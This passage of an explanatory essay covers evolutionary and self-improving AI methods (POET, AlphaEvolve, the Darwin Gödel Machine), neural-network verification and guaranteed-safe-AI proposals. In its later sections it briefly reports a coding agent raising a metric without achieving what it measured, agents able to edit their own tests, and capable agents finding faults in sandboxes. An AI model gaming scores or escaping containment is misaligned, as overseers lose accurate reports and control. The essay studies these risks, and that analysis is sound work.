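Their mathematics explains why the method can succeed. As the number of weights *d* grows, the averaged step approaches the ordinary gradient if the mutation size σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. A mutation's total length is about σ√*d*, so this condition keeps all the mutants close to their parent, where the score changes almost linearly. With larger mutations the two methods differ, and Qiu and colleagues argue that the blurring is then an advantage because it favours weights whose neighbours also do well. But when mutations are small, the better evolution strategies work, the more closely they resemble gradient training.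 Both methods also draw on the same human text and scores that people wrote.

### Searching without a goal, and moving the goal

If the score rewards robots for getting close to the maze exit, an approximate gradient still leads the search into the dead end beside the exit. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search avoids this because it rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones.

The designer directs the search by choosing which differences in behaviour count as new, and a good choice contains much of the solution. If a robot's behaviour is defined as the square where it stops, a maze of 100 by 100 squares allows only 10,000 behaviours, so a search for new ones will soon cover most of the maze. If the designer recorded the robot's position at ten moments instead, there would be up to 10⁴⁰ possible behaviours, and the search could keep finding new ones almost indefinitely without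 reaching the exit. The first search is manageable because the designer knew that the stopping place matters, and nobody has a comparably short description of behaviour for general intelligence.

Novelty search also does not change the maze. Jiang and colleagues argue that a fixed simulator limits what any agent can learn, because an agent learns nothing from a challenge it has mastered and very little from one far beyond its ability. Even a simulator with adjustable settings can offer only the experiences its designers allowed for. Jiang and colleagues propose looking for new problems at the boundary of what the agent can do.

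POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, puts a version of this into practice by evolving worlds together with the agents in them. Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced it in 2019. Each world is an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, and a handful of numbers describe it, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the stumps. The process runs as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with flat ground and one walker, and improves the walker with evolution strategies.
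2. Once a walker copes well, the algorithm mutates its course to make new ones.
3. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and prefers those that differ most from earlier courses.
4. Each surviving course gets its own walker, which continues to improve there.
5. From time to time the algorithm tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces the resident if a visitor does better.

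The fifth step helped one walker find a better gait. The walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, dragging a knee, and further training there did not help. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the copy's descendant returned to flat ground, it walked upright and faster, and soon replaced the original. POET also solved courses that evolution strategies could not solve from scratch. Walkers trained from scratch on those courses tended to stop in front of an obstacle rather than risk a fall.

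People gave POET its direction by writing the score for walking, the limits on difficulty and the measure of novelty. They also wrote the list of possible obstacles. A run can never produce a course with a river or a rival walker, because none of the numbers that describe a course represents either one.

POET's walkers are also specialists. Jiang and colleagues call one system more general than another if it reaches a passing standard on more tasks and does at least as well on the rest of the tasks the other can pass. POET produces a growing collection of walkers, each good at one course, and no single walker needs to become more general in this sense. Still, POET is good evidence that a changing set of challenges can lead to abilities that direct training for the final challenge misses.

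### Three things to learn instead of design

Clune, one of POET's inventors, regards it as a first step towards what he calls an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much as possible of what people now design. Clune divides the work into three parts, or pillars:

- **Learned architectures.** The algorithm searches for the structure of the network, including how its layers connect. Clune thinks it might rediscover features that people invented, or find better ones.
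- **Learned learning algorithms.** The algorithm searches for the rules by which a network changes with experience, including how it explores and plans. Researchers call this meta-learning.
- **Generated environments.** The algorithm produces the problems from which the network learns. Language, cooperation and competition might then arise because the problems reward them.

Clune's case rests partly on the history of computer vision. Researchers first wrote the rules for recognising objects by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too, and worked better. By 2019, an automatic search had also designed the network with the best published result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Clune expects the same shift away from hand design in the rest of machine learning.

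This is a fair reading of computer vision, but we can infer little from it about the resources the next stage will need. In every example, people had a large set of labelled images and a clear score that defined success for the search. The third pillar has to produce the problems as well as the solutions, and Clune considers it the hardest and least understood of the three.

His other argument is that this is the only approach certain to work, because evolution on Earth has already done it. He wants to find out what drove evolution's success and build something that needs far less computation, rather than copy evolution itself. He accepts that researchers may have to supply some of the ingredients, such as the types of artificial neuron. His confidence comes from the success of undirected evolution, but he leaves open how much direction people should add.

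### Letting a language model propose the mutations

All the methods described so far choose mutations blindly and add direction afterwards. Random changes are particularly wasteful in computer code, so Ray had to invent a special language for Tierra. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier self-improving programs had to search vast spaces of low-level code or raw network weights. Large language models shrink that search, because most of the changes they suggest resemble something a programmer might write.

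Using a language model to propose mutations can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find an improvement. Suppose an improvement requires ten particular symbols in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Random mutation would need about 10⁴⁷ attempts. If a language model gave each correct symbol a probability of one in four, it would need about a million. The one-in-four figure is only illustrative, but the model does save attempts when the improvement resembles code that people have written before. If the improvement is unlike any existing code, the model's bias toward familiar code could make it harder to find than it would be with random mutation.

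Evolution through Large Models, a 2022 method, was an early demonstration of adding direction to evolution. It replaces random mutation with a language model trained on code, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

The best-known success is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program, the evaluator, which runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly selects earlier programs from a database and prompts Google's Gemini models with these programs and their scores to generate an edit. The evaluator scores each edited program, and promising programs enter the database as possible parents. The Gemini models' weights do not change during the search.

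In one result, AlphaEvolve found a procedure that multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices in 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method twice handles the 4 by 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such procedures, starting from one that was itself a gradient method. The evaluator could check each procedure exactly and count its multiplications.

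Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. Within Google, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up part of Gemini's training, which shortened the whole process by 1 per cent.

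These results depended on both repeated selection and what the language model had learned from people's code. In tests on two problems, AlphaEvolve performed worse when the model worked only from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. It also performed worse with a smaller model.

They needed the evaluator just as much, and Novikov and colleagues name this dependence as the main limitation. A computer can check in moments whether a proposed matrix procedure is correct. But many scientific ideas need a laboratory experiment to test them, and a proposal for a better form of general intelligence might need years of testing by people who disagree about what to test.

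This difficulty dates back to at least the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that revised its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recall a criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. AlphaEvolve's user does that work in advance by writing the evaluator.

Newer systems extend the editing to more of the machinery. Yu and colleagues' HADA, which uses two language-model agents, evolves optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a function. One agent edits the optimiser, and the other edits the instructions that both agents follow. (The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar idea to a coding agent's own program.) Yu and colleagues report that, after 100 rounds of editing, HADA's optimisers beat the best human-designed ones on three kinds of test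 problem. The score for each run was:

(f₀ − f_T) / (f₀ − f*)

Here f₀ is the value at the start, f_T is the lowest value found by the end, and f* is the lowest value possible. A perfect run scores 1. The formula works only when people already know f*, as they do for test functions they constructed. HADA can change its search method, but people still define what counts as an improvement.

### What carries over to undirected evolution

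None of these successes came from creatures that merely survived and reproduced. Evolution strategies succeeded by approximating a gradient. AlphaEvolve combines an exact evaluator with a language model trained by gradient descent on human writing. These results are good reasons to use selection as one tool among several, but they are almost no evidence that selection without a score could produce general AI.

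Even the gains in speed are hard to transfer. EGGROLL can test a million mutants because each differs from the same parent by one small mutation, so they can share most of the arithmetic. On the beach, each lineage adds its own mutations, and after a few thousand generations two creatures may have almost no computation in common that a chip could do once for both. Resetting them all to one parent at every step would let them share arithmetic again, but it would also end the independent lineages that undirected evolution depends on.

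POET and novelty search come closer to supporting undirected evolution. They show that variety and changing challenges can get a search past obstacles where optimizing a fixed score gets stuck, and a rich enough world might supply both by itself, as other organisms did on Earth. Ray hoped Tierra would do this, but its novelty faded. POET kept producing novelty for longer by filtering every new course for difficulty and novelty, which nothing in Tierra or on the beach does.

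Defenders of undirected evolution could point out that animals also learn during their lives. An animal can take in a correction every time it burns itself or misses a jump, so it is not limited to one number per life. Selection produced that ability without anyone's help. If a simulated world produced good learners, its creatures would no longer have to rely on mutation for every improvement. This is the strongest reason to keep trying, and it is why Clune's second pillar matters so much. But selection would have to produce the first good learning rule at the slow rate, and the creatures on the beach have not started to evolve one, since their weights are fixed at birth.

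## Why an evolved system comes without a proof, and how much can be recovered

If selection did produce a creature that learned well, the people running the simulated world would know only how it had behaved so far. Selection keeps candidates for their results, without any argument that those results will continue. Two self-improving programs with similar names show what such an argument would involve and why engineers usually do without one.

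### Proving a change or trying it

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts from axioms, statements that it takes as true. These describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designer knows about its surroundings, and a utility function, which defines success as a number. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step *t* to the end of its life at step *T*:

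u = expected value of r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)

One part of the program, the proof searcher, tries out new pieces of code together with possible proofs about them. The machine switches to new code when the searcher finds a valid proof that switching now gives a higher utility than carrying on. Carrying on includes searching for something better, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than continuing to search. The new code may even replace the proof searcher.

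The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it must also ignore any it cannot prove in time. Schmidhuber thought this was no great loss, because people cannot do much either when nobody can prove that a rewrite helps.

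People can, however, try the rewrite and see. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a program that does this. It improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such an agent help. A new testing tool might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying language model was trained, and nobody has axioms for that. Their program works as follows:

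1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to a larger set.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

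The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solved only a fifth and has no children gets 0.047, so weak agents still have a chance to lead somewhere.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in Python. The original agent had solved 20.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agents had gained more precise editing tools, and they made several attempts at a task before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method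 missing, and compared them on the smaller samples of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters most here, which fits what Lehman and Stanley found about searches that only follow the best score. But the comparison is not at equal cost, because a full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each.

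All of these agents depend on foundation models whose weights never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits, and the program improved only the tools and instructions around it. The rules for choosing parents were also fixed. The results therefore do not show that the loop could improve a foundation model, which Zhang and colleagues leave for future work.

SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These faults make 50 per cent a poor estimate of how many software problems the agent can solve, but they do not explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the original agent used the same language model and faced the same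 tests. Zhang and colleagues also reported that, in a separate experiment, an agent raised its score on a metric without achieving what the metric was supposed to measure.

Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. A Gödel machine would never damage itself in this way if its axioms were true, but nobody has built a practical one. Ren and colleagues call the Gödel machine the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. They also describe Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, a compromise from the 1990s that lets a program change itself without a proof but later undoes changes that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

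Some systems are further from proof than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because they let the program edit more of itself. According to Yu and colleagues, Gödel Agent (2024), Hyperagents (2026) and their own system, HADA, can also rewrite the procedure they use to make changes. HADA's agents have permission to edit the whole project they are improving, and Yu and colleagues list the testing procedure among its files. If the agents can change the test, a rising score is weaker evidence of improvement than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the benchmark is outside the code the agents edit.

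### No specification to prove

A proof needs a specification, and nobody has one for most of what people want from general AI. Zhang and colleagues wanted a better coding agent and used benchmark scores in place of a definition of "better", but an undirected world has no such score.

Writing a specification is hard for narrow tasks too. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems in which a chatbot must recognise when someone asks whether it is human. The specification should cover every way of asking, but the researchers who proposed the problems generated only some rewordings of each question. They represented each rewording as a point with 30 coordinates and drew the smallest box containing those points. A verifier can prove that the network gives the right label everywhere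 in the box. But the box may miss a rewording that nobody generated, and it contains points that match no sentence.

A programmer who writes a system by hand has the same difficulty specifying its overall purpose. But to write each part, they have to decide what it should do, and those decisions give them many small specifications that a proof could use. Evolution produces the parts without anyone making those decisions, so it doesn't supply these specifications.

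### No structure that helps a proof

Those small specifications let a programmer prove a large system one part at a time. Suppose a program has ten parts, each with 1,000 possible states. A checker may need to examine about 10,000 states if each part has a clear task and affects the others only through a simple interface. But if any part can affect any other in any way, the checker may need to examine up to 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ combinations.

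Nothing in selection keeps the parts separate. In the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed, 22 of the 35 instructions needed for the hardest function also served simpler functions. This reuse made the hardest function easier to evolve, but someone proving one function correct would have to reason about the others too.

Two systems can behave identically but differ in how hard they are to prove safe. Relusplitter, one of the competition's tools, rewires a neural network so that every input still gives the same output but a proof takes more work. Selection on behaviour alone cannot favour either version, so it will produce the easily proved one only by luck, or if such networks happen to be easier to evolve.

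### What Rice's theorem rules out

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others do not. This rules out a general program that could automatically check any evolved system.

To see why, suppose we had an algorithm that could perfectly check whether a program ever deletes a file. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed-off simulation, then deletes a file if P stops. The new program deletes a file only if P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

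The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program. A checker can also answer "don't know" in difficult cases, and a designer can discard every candidate that gets this answer, since selection discards most candidates anyway. The theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size and limited precision, because the network finishes after a known number of operations and has a finite number of possible inputs, which a computer could in principle try one by one.

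Checking a neural network's properties can take too long. In their 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems has a running time that, in the worst cases, explodes as the problem grows.

The networks in question use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. One ReLU neuron is enough to encode a condition from a logic puzzle, such as "A or C is true, or B is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron computes

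max(0, B − A − C)

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such neuron for each condition can add up the failures, and a few more neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches zero is then the same task as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes 100 networks made from puzzles in this way, with up to 100 inputs each.

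NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a network that flies an aircraft may be much easier to check than one built to encode a hard puzzle. Only attempts to verify real networks can show how much easier.

### How far network verifiers reach

Verifiers avoid testing inputs one at a time by working out what a whole range of inputs could produce. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

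output = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the first and second neurons each give a value between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for the output, which is too wide to prove the specification.

The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x is at least y, the second neuron gives 0, so the output is at most 1. If y is larger, the first neuron gives 0, and the output is again at most 1. The specification therefore holds for every input, including the infinitely many never tested. Each added neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of neurons on and off, so a good verifier must settle huge numbers of them at once.

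In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the specification in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification, in 1,182. That is an impressive 94 per cent, but almost a third of the problems came from the chatbot set, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. The winning tool's results on other sets show more of the range:

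| Task of the networks | Approximate number of weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping simple control systems safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Labelling small images, with a short time limit | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Labelling small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

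The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights. A beach creature's network has 22,465, which is well within the range verifiers can handle. But most specifications for the larger networks are local. For example, a specification may require that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph do not change its label, but it covers only that photograph. The control systems in the first row are an exception because their specifications cover every state within fixed limits, but those states consist of only two to six numbers.

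Language models are far beyond this. They use an architecture called the transformer, and the competition's transformers for labelling images have about 70,000 weights and two or three layers. The team that proposed them kept them small and simplified a standard component because transformers are so difficult to verify.

Even a successful proof usually has a gap, because it treats arithmetic as exact while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that whether an input very close to the limit counts as a counterexample can depend on how the computer carries out the calculation.

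### Losses that gradient training shares

Most of the competition's networks came from gradient training, so these limits do not arise from evolution. If evolution and gradient training produced the same weights, verifying them would be the same task. Today's language models also lack a specification of good behaviour, and nobody has proved that they behave well in general. Anyone who objects to evolved AI because it is unproven has the same reason to object to leading AI systems.

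Gradient training has an advantage when a specification exists, because the designer can make the network easier to verify. In certified training, the network learns to reduce an error that includes an estimate of how badly it could do anywhere in a range of inputs. One network in the competition, trained this way on small photographs, labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent would keep the right label under any change to the pixels of up to 2/255 of their full range. A wider version labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the verified share fell to 60.3 per cent and the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often.

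Evolution with a score can copy this by rewarding candidates for how much of their behaviour a verifier can prove. Undirected evolution could do so only if the designer added a criterion, which would make it partly directed.

Evolution can also lose two advantages of most gradient-trained networks, their fixed structure and their final set of weights. If it changes program text, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, its candidates may run forever or have no fixed structure, and verifiers built for networks do not apply. Engineers can freeze a trained network's weights and study them for months, whereas every birth on the beach produces different weights that need their own proof. Engineers could freeze one creature and take it out of the world, but the proof would cover only that creature, not its descendants.

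### What tests provide instead

Where a proof is out of reach, engineers rely on tests, and statistics can say how much these are worth. Suppose a system has an unknown chance *p* of failing on each trial, and it passes *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, set this to 0.05:

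(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 60 passes in a row, a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent is still plausible, and after 3,000 passes, a rate of up to about one in a thousand is. For aircraft systems whose failure would be catastrophic, a common target is less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Many copies could run at once, but few projects could afford enough of them, and the count would have to restart after any change to the system.

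The bound holds only for conditions like those of the test. A beach creature that always found its way home on islands could pass 3,000 trials there and still die of thirst beside a lake, where walking straight east or west may not lead to water. The bound also assumes that trials are random, but an attacker looks for one that fails. A network might mislabel one in a million random variations of an image, and someone who can compute its gradients may find that variation in seconds. This was part of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to evolved code, which he said may do what was asked in the tested circumstances and also do something else.

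Selection weakens test results in another way. Imagine 1,000 candidates that are all equally good and solve half of all tasks. On a test of 60 tasks, each solves 30 on average, but luck spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

√(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9 tasks

The best of 1,000 such scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average, or about 42 tasks solved. The winner appears to solve 70 per cent of the tasks, although it is no better than the rest. Evolution selects candidates this way in every generation, so the score that got a candidate selected nearly always overstates its ability.

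The remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this on Polyglot. Their best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so easier tasks probably don't explain the gap. Lucky selection may account for much of it, and some improvements may have suited those 50 tasks in particular.

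Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other language models. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained just over one percentage point when it used either Claude model. They conclude that the improvements are general. The SWE-bench results support this well, but the small gain on Polyglot could easily be chance.

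### Making proof a condition of selection

When a specification exists, a designer can require a proof before accepting a candidate. In counterexample-driven genetic programming, which Krzysztof Krawiec and colleagues introduced in 2017, evolution and a verifier take turns. Suppose the aim is a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The specification is that the result is at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them. A run might go like this:

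1. Evolution proposes "return *a*". The verifier finds that this fails when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and the pair becomes the first test.
2. "Return *b*" passes the test, but the verifier finds that it fails when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. That becomes the second test.
3. "Return *a* + *b*" passes both tests. The verifier finds that it fails when both numbers are 1.
4. Evolution eventually proposes "if *a* is greater than *b*, return *a*, otherwise return *b*". The verifier proves that no counterexample exists, and the search ends.

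A demand for proof alone would give no credit for partial success, because a proof either exists or doesn't, like the 100-bit string that counts only when complete. The growing list of tests solves this by giving credit for passing, say, four tests out of five, and the verifier chooses tests that expose real mistakes.

The finished program has a full proof even though its parts came from random changes, so evolution and proof are compatible, at least for small programs with exact specifications. Larger systems would need far more computing power. If a run produced a million neural networks and each took 100 seconds to verify, one machine would need more than three years to check them all. A designer could instead score each network with a rough, quick estimate and fully verify only the best candidates.

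Another option is to restrict what can evolve. The competition includes a type of network called a two-level lattice, whose design allows much faster verification. A genome that could describe only such networks would make every candidate easier to verify, but it might exclude the designs needed for the search to succeed.

### Checking the answer

Many uses of AI require only a correct answer, not a proof about the system that produced it. For example, if an evolved program outputs two factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. The exact evaluator in AlphaEvolve works on this principle.

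Vibecheck, the tool that came second in Ladner and colleagues' verification competition, was mostly the work of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, over two months. When Vibecheck reports that a network breaks its specification, it has to supply an input that causes the violation. The organisers then run the network on that input, so they can check the result without trusting Vibecheck or knowing how it works.

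Vibecheck's claims that a specification always holds are harder to check, because no single input can confirm them. The organisers could catch a false claim if another tool found a valid counterexample, and they recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck. But they would miss a false claim if no tool found a counterexample. They therefore hope eventually to require every verifier to write out its proofs, which a much simpler program could then check line by line.

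This approach works when checking an answer is easier than finding it. It covers much of mathematics and parts of programming, but not tasks like planning how to run a company, where the effects of a plan may appear only years later. General AI would have to do many tasks that are hard to check in this way.

### Guarding each action

A system that acts continuously may leave no time to check a finished answer. Engineers can instead put a simple program between the system and the world to block any action that might lead to trouble and switch to a fallback. They then need proofs only about this program and the fallback, not about the system itself.

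A guard could protect a beach creature from dying of thirst. Suppose, for simplicity, that every action uses one unit of water and moves the creature at most one cell, and that the nearest water is *d* cells away. The guard lets the network act only if the creature has at least *d* + 2 units. After that action, the creature has at least *d* + 1 units left and is at most *d* + 1 cells from water, so it can still get there. If the creature has fewer than *d* + 2 units, the guard takes over and walks it to the water, using one unit per cell. A creature that starts with enough units to reach water will therefore always have enough, whatever its network's 22,465 weights are.

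The proof is short because the guard has the map and the rules. It would no longer hold if another creature blocked the way. It covers only thirst, so a designer would need another guard for every other danger. A guard that was too cautious would keep the creature at sea, where it could never reach the food on land.

Zhang and colleagues used looser guards of this kind. They ran their agents under strict time limits in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments that restrict what a program can affect. They also suggest exploring a part of the system that could stop the rest and that the agents cannot modify. Neither guard comes with a proof. A sandbox is itself a large program that may have faults, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them.

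### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed extending this idea to powerful AI using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one in a million chance of a given harm.

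A Gödel machine has much the same structure. Its axioms about its surroundings serve as the world model, its utility function as the specification, and its proof searcher as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, want people to agree on the model and the specification, and they want to prove safety instead of improvement. Their approach doesn't depend on how the AI was produced, so in principle it would work for an evolved system as well as for a trained one.

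Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof holds only for the symbols it is about, and that the most serious threats involve people and living things too complex to model in enough detail. A proof that a molecule is harmless, for example, would need a model of the human body that nobody has.

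Supporters can reply that good models of some parts of the world already exist, and that future AI could help write more. Power grids are a promising case because engineers know the equations. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes neural networks that plan how much each generator should produce, with specifications about overloaded lines and unsafe voltages. But the team that proposed these problems says the changes in demand it considers do not exactly match physical laws.

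For now, Dickson's objection seems decisive against a proof that a general AI will never cause serious harm, because both the world model and the specification are missing. The objection is much weaker against narrower guarantees. The designer of a simulated world could more realistically hope to prove that no program inside it can write to memory outside it. Such a proof would not cover what the people watching might do with the information the simulation shows them.

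## Why an evolved system is hard to explain, and when it is not

An explanation can help people predict behaviour that no proof covers. An evolved system can be hard to explain even when it is tiny. The best-known example is an electronic circuit with 32 working parts.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving the circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite at any time. It had 64 by 64 cells, of which Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner. The circuit received tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz and had to output a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other.

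This would be easy for a circuit with a clock to time the input, but this one had no clock. A cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought a hundred such cells could not perform the task alone.

Each genome had 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, and the first 50 genomes were random. To score a genome, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best genome survived unchanged, and the other 49 in each new generation inherited bits from the better parents, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes were gone. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

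As the circuit evolved, its output took on shapes that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers make sure that each cell settles to on or off before anything else depends on it. The score did not require this, so the evolved circuit could also use anything a cell does between those two states.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at constant values one after another, and kept each one constant unless performance fell. The circuit did not need 68 of the 100 cells. Some of the other 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of these constant ruined the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

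The circuit worked perfectly over the roughly 10-degree Celsius range in which it had evolved. At 43 degrees, or at 23.5 with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output briefly flickered to the wrong value for one of the tones. When Thompson loaded the same genome onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It also did worse on other chips of the same model. These losses are smaller than the total failure that some retellings describe, but a conventional digital design would normally work on any chip of that model.

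### What later analysis explained

Investigators later found that the circuit needs only a single pulse to recognise a tone. The pulse lasts 50 or 500 millionths of a second, depending on the tone, and while it lasts every feedback loop in the circuit settles into a fixed state. Within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends, the output takes the right value. The circuit must keep some trace of the pulse's length, although nothing in it appears to change during the pulse.

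The investigators checked this by measuring power consumption, which stayed at its resting level during the pulse, and by building a trap on the chip to catch very short signals, which caught none. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy made from separate chips could tell the tones apart. The investigators' best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere that the circuit diagram does not show.

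They could explain most of what happens next. When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and its first oscillations depend on how long the pulse lasted. Two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The timing of signals between the parts is critical, and the unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

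This partial explanation was still useful. Every high input resets the loops to the same state, so problems are unlikely to build up over time and make the circuit malfunction after months of use. A test of a few seconds could not rule out such a malfunction. However, the explanation cannot be used to predict how well the circuit would work on an untested chip.

### Why selection makes explanation difficult

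Someone studying a machine that a person designed can ask what each part is for. Thompson notes that engineers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at each level, because they could not handle the system's full physics at once. These limits make a system possible to design and to understand, but evolution does not need them.

Evolved parts also tend to serve several functions, as they did in Avida, so disabling one part disrupts several functions at once. If each of the circuit's 32 working cells had a separate job, it would be enough to run 32 tests, disabling a different cell in each. But if any combination of cells could matter, there would be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations to test, which would take about 680 years at five seconds per test.

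Inactive material adds to the work, and selection can favour it. Suppose every one of the 1,800 bits in Thompson's genome mattered. With an average of 2.7 random mutations, the chance that a child escapes all harm is

e^(−2.7) ≈ 7%

If only the bits for 32 cells matter, the average number of harmful mutations falls to 2.7 × 0.32 = 0.86, and the chance rises to

e^(−0.86) ≈ 42%

This calculation is rough because it ignores the mixing of parents' genomes and treats every mutation in a working cell as harmful. But Thompson also thought the small working core might not be due to chance. Anyone who wants to explain such a system first has to find the core.

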